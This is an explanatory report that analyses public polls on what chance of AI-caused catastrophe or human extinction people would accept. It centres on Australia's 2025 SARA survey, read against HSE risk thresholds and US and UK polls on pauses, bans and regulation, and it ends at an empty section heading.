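# Public polling on how much risk of AI-caused human extinction people would accept

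## What does it mean to ask people for a tolerable chance of human extinction?

Some surveys ask the public how large a chance of a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI) they would accept, usually in return for AI's possible benefits. The most extreme of these disasters is human extinction. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that forecasters with proven records fear AI could enable biological weapons or nuclear strikes, or bring threats that nobody has yet considered.

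The answers matter because someone has to decide how much of this risk is too much. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system in which AI developers estimate the risks of their products and regulators compare the estimates with a threshold society has set in advance. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to democratic deliberation. A survey is a cheap, rough way to find out what threshold citizens would favour before deliberating. Few pollsters have asked about explicit probabilities, and the main attempt is a 2025 Australian survey.

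### Forecasts and limits

Polls about AI and extinction are common, but most don't measure what chance of extinction people would accept. In October 2025 the Australian polling company Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 adults by text message whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". A quarter said yes and three quarters said no. Someone who said yes could put the chance at one in a thousand or at even odds, and Roy Morgan did not ask what chance respondents would accept. The result therefore shows neither a 25% chance of extinction nor that 75% of Australians are content with the risk.

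A person's *expected probability* is how likely they think the harm is. Their *acceptable limit* is the highest probability of that harm they would accept.

Suppose a survey respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100, but says the highest chance she would accept is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Her limit is a thousand times lower than her forecast, but the two answers are consistent. Similarly, someone who lives below a cracked dam may think it has a 10% chance of bursting this winter and also think that no dam above a town should have more than a tiny chance of bursting. They base the forecast on evidence about the dam, and the limit on their values and the dam's benefits.

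Ruth might also change one number without changing the other. A convincing new safety technique should lower her forecast but gives her no reason to change her limit. If she learned that AI would cure her daughter's illness, she might raise her limit and keep the same forecast. Her neighbour might expect a 0.1% chance and be willing to accept 1%, in which case he has no complaint about the way things are going, while Ruth has a serious one. A pollster who collected only forecasts would learn that Ruth is more pessimistic than her neighbour, but would miss this difference.

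### What counts as extinction

Extinction means the death of every human. Some surveys broaden the outcome to include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. Someone who would accept a small chance of this broader outcome might not accept the same chance of everyone dying.

"Catastrophe" is an even looser term for a disaster short of extinction, and its size depends on who wrote the survey. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on expert judgments, counts as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (a sum that single hurricanes have exceeded), or the collapse of democratic norms. Other researchers reserve the word for the death of a tenth of humanity, which today would be more than 800 million people. A respondent could reasonably accept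 a 5% chance of a $100 billion loss and refuse a far smaller chance of extinction, so a percentage means little without the definition.

### Chances per year and chances per century

Forecasters of AI disaster usually give a *cumulative* probability, the chance that it happens at some point in a long period, such as before 2100. Safety regulators mostly work with an *annual* probability, the chance in any one year. Comparing the two requires converting one into the other.

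If the cumulative chance of extinction is 5% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, and the annual chance *a* is the same each year, then humanity survives the whole period with probability (1 − *a*)^74, which must equal 95%. Solving for *a* gives 1 − 0.95^(1/74), or about 0.07% a year, slightly more than 1 in 1,500. Dividing 5% by 74 gives almost the same figure, but division is a good approximation only when the total is small. A 50% chance over the same period comes to 0.93% a year, while division gives 0.68%.

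Assuming the risk is the same every year is a simplification. If AI is dangerous, the danger may well be concentrated in the years when the most capable systems first appear. In that case, this assumption would understate the risk in those years and overstate it in the rest.

### Acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable risk

Regulators had to set limits on risk long before AI. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, built its framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards. HSE says on its website that it still uses the framework and that the principles have not changed.

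In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator HSE sorts risks into three regions. *Broadly acceptable* risks are those people treat as trivial in daily life. *Unacceptable* risks are those HSE would rule out whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. *Tolerable* risks lie between the two. HSE uses the term for risks that society as a whole is willing to live with to secure certain benefits, confident that they are worth taking and properly controlled. It insists that tolerable does not mean acceptable, and some people may still object to a tolerable risk. Operators must assess tolerable risks on the best available evidence, keep them as low as is reasonably practicable, and review them as knowledge changes.

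For risks of death HSE attaches numbers to the boundaries:

- A risk to one person of 1 in a million a year marks the line between broadly acceptable and tolerable.
- For members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society", the line between tolerable and unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 a year. For workers it is 1 in 1,000.
- An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

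HSE describes these figures as guidelines to be read with common sense, and says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries keep risks well below them. In the late 1990s, a member of the British public had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance per year of dying from a fire, explosion or poisoning caused by gas.

Ruth's limit of 1 in 10,000 is the same number as HSE's limit for the public, but hers covers the rest of the century and HSE's covers a single year. A risk at HSE's limit for 74 years would add up to about 0.74%, so Ruth's limit is about 74 times stricter.

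Applying HSE's numbers to extinction raises a harder problem. With an ordinary hazard, the chance of an accident is much higher than the chance that a given person dies in it, since most people live nowhere near the plant. With extinction the two chances are the same. If the chance of extinction this year is 1 in 10,000, each living person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that way, which is exactly HSE's limit for an individual. That limit takes no account of everybody dying together. HSE's test for large accidents does consider deaths in a single event, but HSE derived it from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE also admits that it has no agreed way to weigh the fear of harming future generations irreversibly, and holds that society rejects some hazards because the consequences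 are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". On that last view, a survey that offers only a choice of small percentages leaves out an answer people might want to give, which is that no chance of extinction is acceptable.

### Chosen and imposed risk

HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public. Most people have similar intuitions. They will accept risks from climbing mountains or riding motorcycles that they would never accept from a nearby chemical plant.

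In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates per hour of exposure with the benefits people drew from various activities. He concluded that the public accepts risks roughly a thousand times greater when it chooses them than when it does not. Starr inferred these preferences from behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975), commenting on his work in *Revealed Preferences*, pointed out that the alternative is to ask people directly in surveys.

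Starr's method assumes that a society has accepted the risks it runs. A study in the 1970s soon gave psychologists reason to doubt this. In it, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies and thought most of the current risks were too high. They would accept more risk from things they found more beneficial, which agrees with Starr, but how much they would accept also depended on the type of risk. Later research on risk perception found that it matters whether people chose the hazard, whether they have any control over it, how much they dread it, how uncertain the experts are, and whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. We can learn little about the size of these effects in the general population from 76 members of one civic group, but their answers do show that a death rate alone will not predict what people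 accept.

There are reasons for the double standard beyond squeamishness. A motorcyclist can slow down or sell the motorcycle, and gets pleasure in return for the danger. Someone living near a plant can escape the danger only by moving house, and the profit may go to others. Human extinction caused by AI would be an extreme case of an imposed risk, since nobody could opt out by declining to use AI. The risk would not be entirely imposed, because citizens vote for the governments that license dangerous industries, and many would share in cheaper medicine or faster growth. Even so, the risks people run on the road or on holiday are a poor basis for a limit on AI risk, because they fall on the voluntary side of Starr's comparison.

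### Four ways of asking

Pollsters have four main ways to get at an acceptable limit. The wordings below are illustrations, not quotations from any survey.

| Kind of question | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Limit | What is the highest chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 that you would accept? |
| Comparison | Should advanced AI be safer than commercial flying, about as safe, or less safe? |
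| Trade | Would you accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe if AI also solved climate change and added 20 years to people's lives? |
| Delay | Would you support waiting ten years for advanced AI if the wait cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? |

The last three follow forms that Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, describes in his summary of the 2025 Australian Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA).

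Asking people for the highest chance of extinction they would tolerate yields a number directly, but few people have practice judging small probabilities. Small risks are easiest to follow in tenfold steps. The Open University teaches that moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 removes 90% of the original risk. A further step to 1 in 100,000 removes only another 9%. A respondent who picks one of these figures over the next may not have a clear sense of the difference.

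Comparison questions leave the arithmetic to the analyst. Most respondents know that flying is very safe, but probably few could put a number on the risk. Noetel uses 1 death in 30 million per flight. To compare that with a forecast for 2100, someone must decide how many flights to treat as equivalent to one year of AI. The precision in the final figure comes from that decision, not from the respondents.

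A trade question includes the benefit, which makes it closer to the choice that HSE's word "tolerable" describes. But each answer gives only a bound on the risk a person would accept. Someone who refuses a 1% chance of extinction has a limit below 1% for that particular trade, perhaps 0.5% or zero, and might answer differently if the benefit were a cure for cancer.

Delay questions test whether people would wait years for safer AI. Someone who supports the ten-year wait thinks that cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% is worth more than having advanced AI a decade sooner. That person may still find 0.5% far too high, so their support does not show that they accept it. Age may also affect answers, since older respondents are more likely to die before the benefits arrive.

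### What a thousand respondents can show

Surveys of this kind typically draw on about 1,000 people, many of them volunteers from online panels. Pollsters call a sample *representative* when they have chosen or weighted the respondents to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. For a random sample of 1,000, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. That is precise enough to tell a large majority from a small minority, but results for subgroups are much less precise. Among 100 respondents in one state or age band, the margin grows to nearly 10 points.

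Changes between two polls need more caution than single results, because both polls contain error. Roy Morgan's figure rose from 20% in 2023 to 25%. If the earlier sample was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so the rise is probably real, though its size is quite uncertain.

These margins cover only random sampling error. Weighting by age and region corrects for having too few young people or Queenslanders, but not for a panel whose members are more comfortable with technology than the general public, which is a serious weakness in a poll about AI. We also cannot infer from a sample of Australians what risk Indians or Americans would accept, although they would die too.

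When most people give very small probabilities, a single extreme answer can also distort the mean. Suppose 999 people give a limit of 0.001% and one careless respondent types 100%. The mean is about 0.1%, a hundred times what almost everyone answered, while the median, or middle answer, is still 0.001%. Anyone reporting the public's average acceptable risk therefore needs to specify whether it is a mean or a median.

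## What risk did Australians say they would accept in the 2025 SARA survey?

In 2025 researchers at the University of Queensland put questions about AI catastrophe to 933 Australians, in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). Noetel reports no mean or median limit, and mentions no question that asked people to name one. He reports how many respondents gave particular answers to comparison, trade and delay questions:

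| Question, as Noetel describes it | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should AI systems meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation? | 94% said yes |
| Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years? | Half would not |
| Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Would you support a 50-year delay? | A majority would |

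These are paraphrases because he does not print the questions, and the account of SARA 2025 below relies on his summary. The full findings are in a technical report that the team compiled on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

The answers seem inconsistent. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as a commercial flight should reject a 1% chance of catastrophe, yet up to half the respondents may have been willing to accept it for a large enough reward. How inconsistent the answers are depends on how people understood the questions. The previous edition of the survey helps explain why the researchers asked these questions.

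### The 2024 survey

The university ran an earlier SARA with a group called Ready Research. Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, 1,141 adults living in Australia filled in an online questionnaire. A panel company, the Online Research Unit, recruited them to quotas for gender, age group and state or territory. The researchers then adjusted the answers using multilevel regression with poststratification. They estimated how each answer varied with sex, age, state and education, so they could predict the answers of a group such as young women with degrees in Tasmania even if few of them had taken part. They then weighted each prediction by the size of that group in the 2021 Census.

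The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the project. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members treat preventing human extinction as a priority. The funder therefore had a view on the subject, which is a reason to read the questions closely but does not make the results wrong.

About one in three respondents thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and AI came third among the likely causes, after nuclear war and climate change. About 80% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When they picked three AI priorities for the Australian government, respondents most often chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Nine in ten wanted a national body to regulate AI, much as the Therapeutic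 Goods Administration regulates medicines.

Yet four in ten supported the development of AI, and only three in ten opposed it. In an online discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that this need not be a contradiction, since Australians support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons, and a wish to be kept safe would lead to both. The researcher did not know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had emphasized the trade-offs more, for example by telling people what they would lose if the government put risk first.

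An important gap in the 2024 survey was that it didn't mention the downsides of caution, such as slower medical progress, so respondents could ask for every safeguard on a list without giving anything up. The trade and delay questions in 2025 at least asked people to consider what they might lose.

The researcher also thought that most people are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%, a range that includes every probability in the 2025 questions (0.5%, 1% and 5%). Some respondents who refused a 1% risk may have been reacting to the idea of a small chance of something terrible, and might also have refused a 0.1% risk.

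### Who answered in 2025

Noetel says much less about the 933 people in the later sample. He does not describe recruitment or weighting, or give field dates, though the date of the technical report means that the team must have finished collecting answers by late November 2025. *UQ Reveals Australia's AI Safety Gap is 4000 Times Bigger Than Thought*, an article on the university careers site Academic Jobs, calls the sample nationally representative and names Alexander Saeri, the contact for the 2024 survey, as co-leader. The article is weak support because it attributes the gap between expectations and reality to failure rates each time someone uses an AI system, whereas Noetel bases it on forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The team probably repeated its 2024 methods, but that is a guess.

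If the sample behaves like a random one, the margins of error at 95% confidence are about 1.5 percentage points on the 94% result, 2.6 points on the 80% result, and 3.2 points on a result near half. Chance alone could not have produced the large majorities. But the true figure for the result near half could easily be 47% or 53%, so we don't know whether most Australians would refuse the 1% trade.

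The makeup of the sample may affect the result more than random sampling error. VOV, Vietnam's national broadcaster, reports in *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI* that in a Resolve Political Monitor poll of Australians, 60% of people who do not use AI said it is endangering humanity and society, against 23% of those who use it. If SARA 2025 again drew on an online panel, it probably included too many AI users, and weighting by age and state would remove only part of that bias. The true share refusing the trade would then be higher than half. The bias could also run the other way if people who worry about AI are more willing to finish a questionnaire about its risks.

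Noetel does not break the answers down by age or sex, or give the share who said they did not know. The nearest substitute is an October 2025 Roy Morgan poll, in which 26% of men, 24% of women and 32% of people aged 25 to 34 said AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades. Those answers are about the risk people expect, and the risk they would accept might vary differently by age and sex. Still, they suggest that surveys of acceptable risk should report results by age.

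### What "as safe as flying" could mean

According to Noetel, 94% of respondents "expect" AI to meet or exceed aviation standards. "Expect" here almost certainly means "demand" rather than "predict", because only 23% trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 83% believe regulation already lags behind the technology.

It is harder to tell which AI systems respondents had in mind. One may have pictured a chatbot, another a driverless car, and a third a future system that can design a virus. Aviation is a natural benchmark for driverless cars, since both carry passengers and we can count the deaths per trip. When asked what stops people using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% said they do not trust the companies that make it. Those are worries about products already on sale. If most of the 94% were thinking of such products, their answer is a sensible demand for consumer safety,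 and we cannot infer from it how much catastrophic risk they would accept.

The 94% also combines people who want AI to be as safe as flying with people who want it to be safer, even a hundred times safer, and Noetel does not separate the two groups.

Matching the safety of air travel would already be a very strict standard. Noetel gives the risk of dying as 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 deaths a year, figures that agree if passengers make about 4.5 billion journeys a year, roughly the world's traffic. Across 8 billion people, 150 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 53 million per person. HSE treats risks below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, so a technology could kill people about 50 times as often as airliners do and still fall within that range.

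### The 1% trade

The gap between a 1% chance of catastrophe and the aviation standard depends on the size of the catastrophe, which Noetel does not define in his summary. The table shows how the gap changes with that size. Expected deaths are the deaths in an outcome multiplied by its probability. The annual figures spread them evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, a period the trade question may not have specified.

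| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths at a 1% chance | Expected deaths per year | Multiple of aviation's 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 135 | 0.9 |
| 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 8 million | 108,000 | 720 |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 80 million | 1.1 million | 7,200 |

If respondents pictured the death of a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance of it means 8 million expected deaths, as many as airline accidents would cause in 53,000 years. That is far below aviation's safety standard. But a respondent who pictured a disaster that kills a million people at some point this century, the smallest death toll that MIT's study counts as catastrophic, could accept a 1% chance of it and still hold AI to the same annual death toll as the airlines. Most respondents are unlikely to have meant this, because few people would think in annual averages, but it shows how much the interpretation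 depends on one undefined word.

Some respondents must have given both answers. If 94% want aviation-level safety and half the sample would accept the trade, at least 44% of the sample gave both answers. That minimum is lower if many of those who did not refuse the trade were undecided. If a fifth of the sample was undecided, 30% would have accepted the trade and at least 24% would have given both answers. A large minority therefore seems to want AI to be as safe as flying and to be ready to accept a risk hundreds or thousands of times greater.

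These people's answers can be consistent. A patient can want hospitals to be as safe as airliners and still consent to an operation with a 1% chance of killing her if it would give her 20 more years of life that she could not get more safely. Similarly, the comparison question appears to have asked how safe AI should be without offering any benefit, while the trade question offered an enormous one. On this reading, people would ideally like AI to be as safe as aviation, but some would put up with more risk in return for that benefit. HSE draws a similar distinction between acceptable and tolerable risk.

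The analogy with the patient fails because she risks only her own life, while a respondent who accepts the trade also risks everyone else's without their consent. That may be why so many refused.

The refusals are striking because the offer is so generous. A respondent with 40 years left to live would lose an average of 0.4 years from a 1% chance of catastrophe, assuming it would kill her, and would gain 20 years in return, 50 times as much. If she cared only about her own life expectancy, she would accept. Refusing makes sense if she also cares about her grandchildren or the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, or if she thinks nobody has the right to gamble with the lives of others.

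Other respondents may have refused for reasons unrelated to risk. Twenty more years may not appeal to someone who imagines spending them in poor health, and some respondents may not have believed that AI could solve climate change. Their refusals don't show how much risk they would accept, whereas someone who would refuse any gamble with humanity's survival has a limit of zero. Noetel does not report how many refusals were of each kind. A follow-up that offered the same benefit at a 0.01% risk would have helped, since people who refuse the smallest risk as firmly as the largest are probably objecting to the gamble itself.

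Taken at face value, the result puts the median acceptable risk for this trade at about 1%. The median is lower if some of those who did not refuse were undecided, because refusals would then outnumber acceptances. The question also presents an extraordinary benefit, 20 years of life, as certain. AI developers cannot promise that, and people who would accept a 1% risk for it may well accept only a lower risk for a vague prospect of faster growth. The median limit for actual AI development is therefore more likely to be below 1% than above it.

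Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimate he cites, a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. The trade question supports a more modest claim, that 2% is twice a risk that half of respondents refused. Both the word "far" and his headline that the safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than people think depend on the aviation answer. Someone who doubts that the 94% were thinking about catastrophe has reason to put more weight on the trade question.

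### Waiting ten or fifty years

The 80% who supported a ten-year delay did not necessarily accept the 0.5% risk that would remain. Someone whose limit is 1 in 10,000 could support the delay even though the remaining risk is 50 times that limit. Someone whose limit is 10% might also support it if they are in no hurry for advanced AI. Because support for the delay is compatible with almost any limit, it does not show whether the public's limit is nearer to the aviation standard or to 1%.

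The survey gives a rough idea of how long people would wait for safety. The 80% would wait ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, an average reduction of 0.45 percentage points for each year of delay. Noetel does not specify what reduction went with the 50-year delay that a majority would accept. If it was the same, the average would be 0.09 points a year, or 9 chances in 10,000.

With a 50-year delay, a respondent aged 40 would be 90 when the technology arrived. If she had 40 years left to live, cutting the probability of catastrophe by 4.5 points would gain her at most 1.8 years of life on average, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone and come soon. In return, she would give up whatever AI could have done for her during those 40 years. If she believed this included the 20 extra years of life in the trade question, and she cared only about herself, she would reject the delay.

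A majority supported the delay anyway. Some of them were probably thinking of people who will outlive them. Others may not expect to miss much. In 2024, about four in ten respondents thought AI would be a net good, and about four in ten thought it would be a net harm. Someone who expects harm would give up nothing by waiting. This makes the 80% harder to interpret, because it mixes people who would sacrifice something for safety with people who would welcome the delay in any case. In describing the question, Noetel mentions the reduction in risk but no benefit that people would have to wait for.

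The promised reduction in risk also seems to matter a good deal. In the Resolve poll, VOV reports, 31% of Australians said that AI development should slow down and 10% supported a pause. Their combined share is about half the support that the ten-year delay received in SARA. The polls are not directly comparable, and VOV does not print the wording either. The most likely explanation for the difference is that SARA respondents were told that ten years would remove nine-tenths of the risk, so they could assume that the delay would work. A government that proposed a real delay could not guarantee this, since researchers might not learn how to make AI safe in that time. Support for a delay that might fail would probably be lower than the 80% in SARA.

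### Trust and regulation

Noetel uses the remaining SARA results, which concern government, to argue against the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body. The Commission regards AI-specific regulation as a "last resort" and would rather rely on existing privacy, consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws. Noetel replies that people hold back from using AI because they do not trust it, and that regulation would increase their trust. Nine in ten respondents said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections would make them trust AI more.

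His evidence that Australians want regulation is stronger than his evidence that it would lead many more of them to use AI. The most common barrier to adoption was privacy, which the Commission thinks existing law can handle. The nine in ten were also predicting their own reactions, and people who say that audits would make them trust a product will not necessarily buy it.

Most respondents favoured caution. 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much. Asked to choose between managing risks and driving innovation, 72% preferred managing risks. The regulation question made people with no opinion pick a side, so many of them may hold their view lightly, but other polls found similar views. In the Resolve poll, 81% thought Australia should bring in rules to control the development of AI, close to the 83% in SARA who said that regulation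 lags behind the technology.

Many respondents probably judged regulation without knowing much about it. *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), by the Australian philanthropic organisation Minderoo Foundation, found that only 9% of Australians had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. Talbot Mills Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,010 adults online for the report, using quotas for age, gender and region. According to Calabrese (2026), in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, the poll ran from 20 to 28 January 2026, at least seven weeks after the SARA survey ended. People can reasonably fear too little regulation without having heard of the institute or the plan, but the 83% is better evidence of general unease about AI than of a considered judgement of Australian policy.

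## What limits have other surveys of the public found?

SARA appears to be the only national survey in which researchers attached explicit probabilities to AI catastrophe and asked people what they would accept. Pollsters in the United States and Britain often ask how likely an AI disaster is, or have people choose between caution and progress without attaching a percentage to either. A small academic study or an unpublished poll may also have asked people for the highest risk they would accept. Even so, basic figures such as the median limit and the share of people whose limit is zero seem to be missing for every country, including Australia.

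Several organisations have studied which disasters people expect. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. This measures how readily AI comes to mind, but someone who lists it may still think the chance is tiny. The *Topline questionnaire* from the Centre for the Governance of AI, another research group, is more careful about the size of the harm. It defines a "global risk" as an event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population, but that wording could cover a long recession as well as mass death.

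### Working back from a choice to a limit

In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American organisation that polls the public on AI regulation, asked 1,228 people to choose between a ban on developing more powerful AI and no regulation at all. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 48% preferred the ban, 18% preferred no regulation, and the remaining third chose neither. Democrats and Republicans favoured the ban almost equally.

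People who preferred the ban presumably think the benefits of unregulated AI do not justify its dangers. If they are worried about catastrophe, they expect a higher chance of it without regulation than they would accept. But their preference for the ban is not enough to determine either number. One respondent may expect a 20% chance of catastrophe and accept up to 5%, while another expects 0.1% and accepts up to 0.01%. Both would choose the ban, though the first would accept a risk 500 times higher.

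A pollster could narrow the range by asking the same people for a forecast. Someone who thinks unregulated AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and would rather ban it probably has a limit below 5%, while someone who makes the same forecast and would let development continue has a limit of at least 5%. Respondents to the survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), an academic study, used a slider to estimate the likelihood that AI would lead to human extinction in the next decade or two. They also answered whether we should accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Combining each person's two answers would put rough bounds on their limit.

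The bounds would be very rough. The slider started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%, so a respondent who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 could not enter that. HSE's limits for ordinary hazards are all below 1%, as is Ruth's limit. People may also want a pause because they fear for their jobs, in which case we can't infer from their answer how much risk of extinction they would accept.

### Waiting for proof of safety

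The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, came closer to asking for a limit. It surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of these, 64% felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, until developers have proved it safe. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

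The 64% combines two groups reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 30% of adults who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and the 34% who would allow it only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable.

The 30% who said "never" must either doubt that anyone could confirm the safety of a superhuman machine or dislike the idea for other reasons, such as its effect on human work. Someone who objected only to the risk, and trusted the confirmation, would have chosen to wait for it. The 30% are therefore not necessarily the people whose limit is zero. Some of the 34% who chose to wait may also have a limit of zero, since they want proof before they agree to anything.

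How strict the 34% are depends on what they would count as proof. Taken literally, proof means certainty, which no engineer can offer. But three-quarters of respondents wanted strong regulation, and they preferred oversight like that of pharmaceuticals to self-regulation by the industry. Drug regulators approve medicines that kill a few patients if the benefits to others are large enough. A respondent thinking of that kind of oversight would accept some risk, but the answers don't show whether it would be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

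The same difficulty affects the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Real switches sometimes fail, and the survey doesn't show what failure rate voters would accept. Many people may not have considered that a switch could fail. When Dupont (2023), of the British polling company Public First, asked people who saw little danger in advanced AI to explain why, many replied that someone could simply turn it off.

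The Future of Life Institute had a stake in the result of its survey. It released the survey alongside a public statement it had organised, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. This demand closely resembles the option that respondents endorsed. Transformer discloses that the institute donates to its publisher. Other pollsters have also found wide support for a pause, which is a milder step, ranging from 48% of Americans in a Politico poll described in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) to 67% in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The institute's finding that a majority wants caution is therefore believable, though a differently worded question might have produced a smaller majority.

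The survey also shows how much people's forecasts can differ from their preferences. The Future of Life Institute reports that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Half believed that developers would build "expert-level" AI, the stage before superhuman AI, with minimal safeguards. At least a fifth of the sample must have given both answers, which means many Americans expect companies to do something that they themselves would not allow.

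### Safety against a lead over China

American politicians who oppose strict rules on AI often argue that regulation would let China take the lead, and several pollsters have asked voters to weigh regulation against that risk. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey by Change Research, the polling company he works for. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers the network's own poll. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites an earlier poll by AIPI.

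| Source and date of poll | Respondents | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen, on AIPI's poll of July 2024 | US voters | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks to the US, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose speed |
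| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter regulation, even if the US might lose its lead to China, or avoiding strict rules to protect the lead | A majority chose stricter regulation |

The Change Research result is the best evidence that voters would make a sacrifice for safety, because its question mentioned that the US might lose its lead. Voters in the Fox News poll could choose careful development while assuming the US would stay ahead. AIPI's 75% probably overstates support for caution in general, because its careful option included keeping weapons from terrorists, which almost everybody wants.

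Choosing caution is a sacrifice only for voters who value a US lead in AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans think it is important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. If Gallup's respondents and Fox News's voters held the same views, at least 59% would both value the lead and choose careful development. But many may not value the lead very highly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

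In both the Fox News and the Associated Press polls, younger people were more cautious than older people. Voters aged 65 and over were among the groups more inclined to go ahead with AI. This fits the idea that older people have less to gain from waiting. But the Fox News question mentioned China rather than medicine or longer lives, so older voters may just care more about rivalry with China.

None of these choices shows how much risk voters would accept, because the questions don't specify the size of the lead or of the reduction in risk. The lead might be six months or ten years, and the safety measures might cut the chance of catastrophe by half or hardly at all. Voters who choose speed may not be more willing to accept catastrophe, since they may think that Chinese developers would be more reckless and that an American lead would be safest for everyone. A better question would be whether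 voters would let the US fall two years behind China if this cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. That would combine the China argument with the reduction in risk that SARA offered Australians, and a pollster could vary the numbers to see when support falls sharply.

### Giving up AI's benefits

Other pollsters have asked whether AI's benefits could justify creating it. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits. Someone who would accept no risk from AI for any reward should agree with that statement, so about half the public does not take that position. The other half agreed, were neutral or were unsure. Asked whether the benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI, 35.6% agreed, and fewer disagreed.

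These answers cover all AI, including the translation apps and medical scanners that people already use. Respondents could welcome those tools and still reject any risk from a superhuman system, as 30% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents might. Few people are likely to want translation apps banned but superintelligence allowed.

Dupont reports two online polls from August and September 2023, each of about 2,000 UK adults, that offered a milder choice. After reading a list of possible benefits and risks, 53% favoured strict regulation of AI even if it slowed the benefits, and only 3% wanted no new regulation. Unlike respondents to the 2024 SARA survey, these people had at least considered what they might lose through caution. The polls were taken before most people used AI regularly, and only 34% of respondents said they had ever used an AI tool to learn about something. In the United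 States, where many more people now use AI, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 Americans wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

Dupont also ran polls that avoided small probabilities by listing possible warning signs, such as AI systems that plan far ahead, create new technologies faster than humans or attack people with weapons or robots. Respondents rated how likely each sign was and how worried they would be if it appeared. They considered outright aggression the least likely, but said that seeing signs of it would make them much more worried. Dupont recommends that governments agree in advance on thresholds of this kind and how to respond to them, because once a new ability has appeared it is too easy to find reasons why it is not so dangerous.

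A pollster could turn this into a limit question by asking which of these events should halt AI development. Most people would find that easier to answer than whether they prefer 0.1% to 0.01%. But such a limit only works if a warning comes before the disaster. Someone who thinks the first sign of danger might be the disaster itself would want to stop earlier, and would again need a probability to say how much earlier.

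### When preventing extinction would come first

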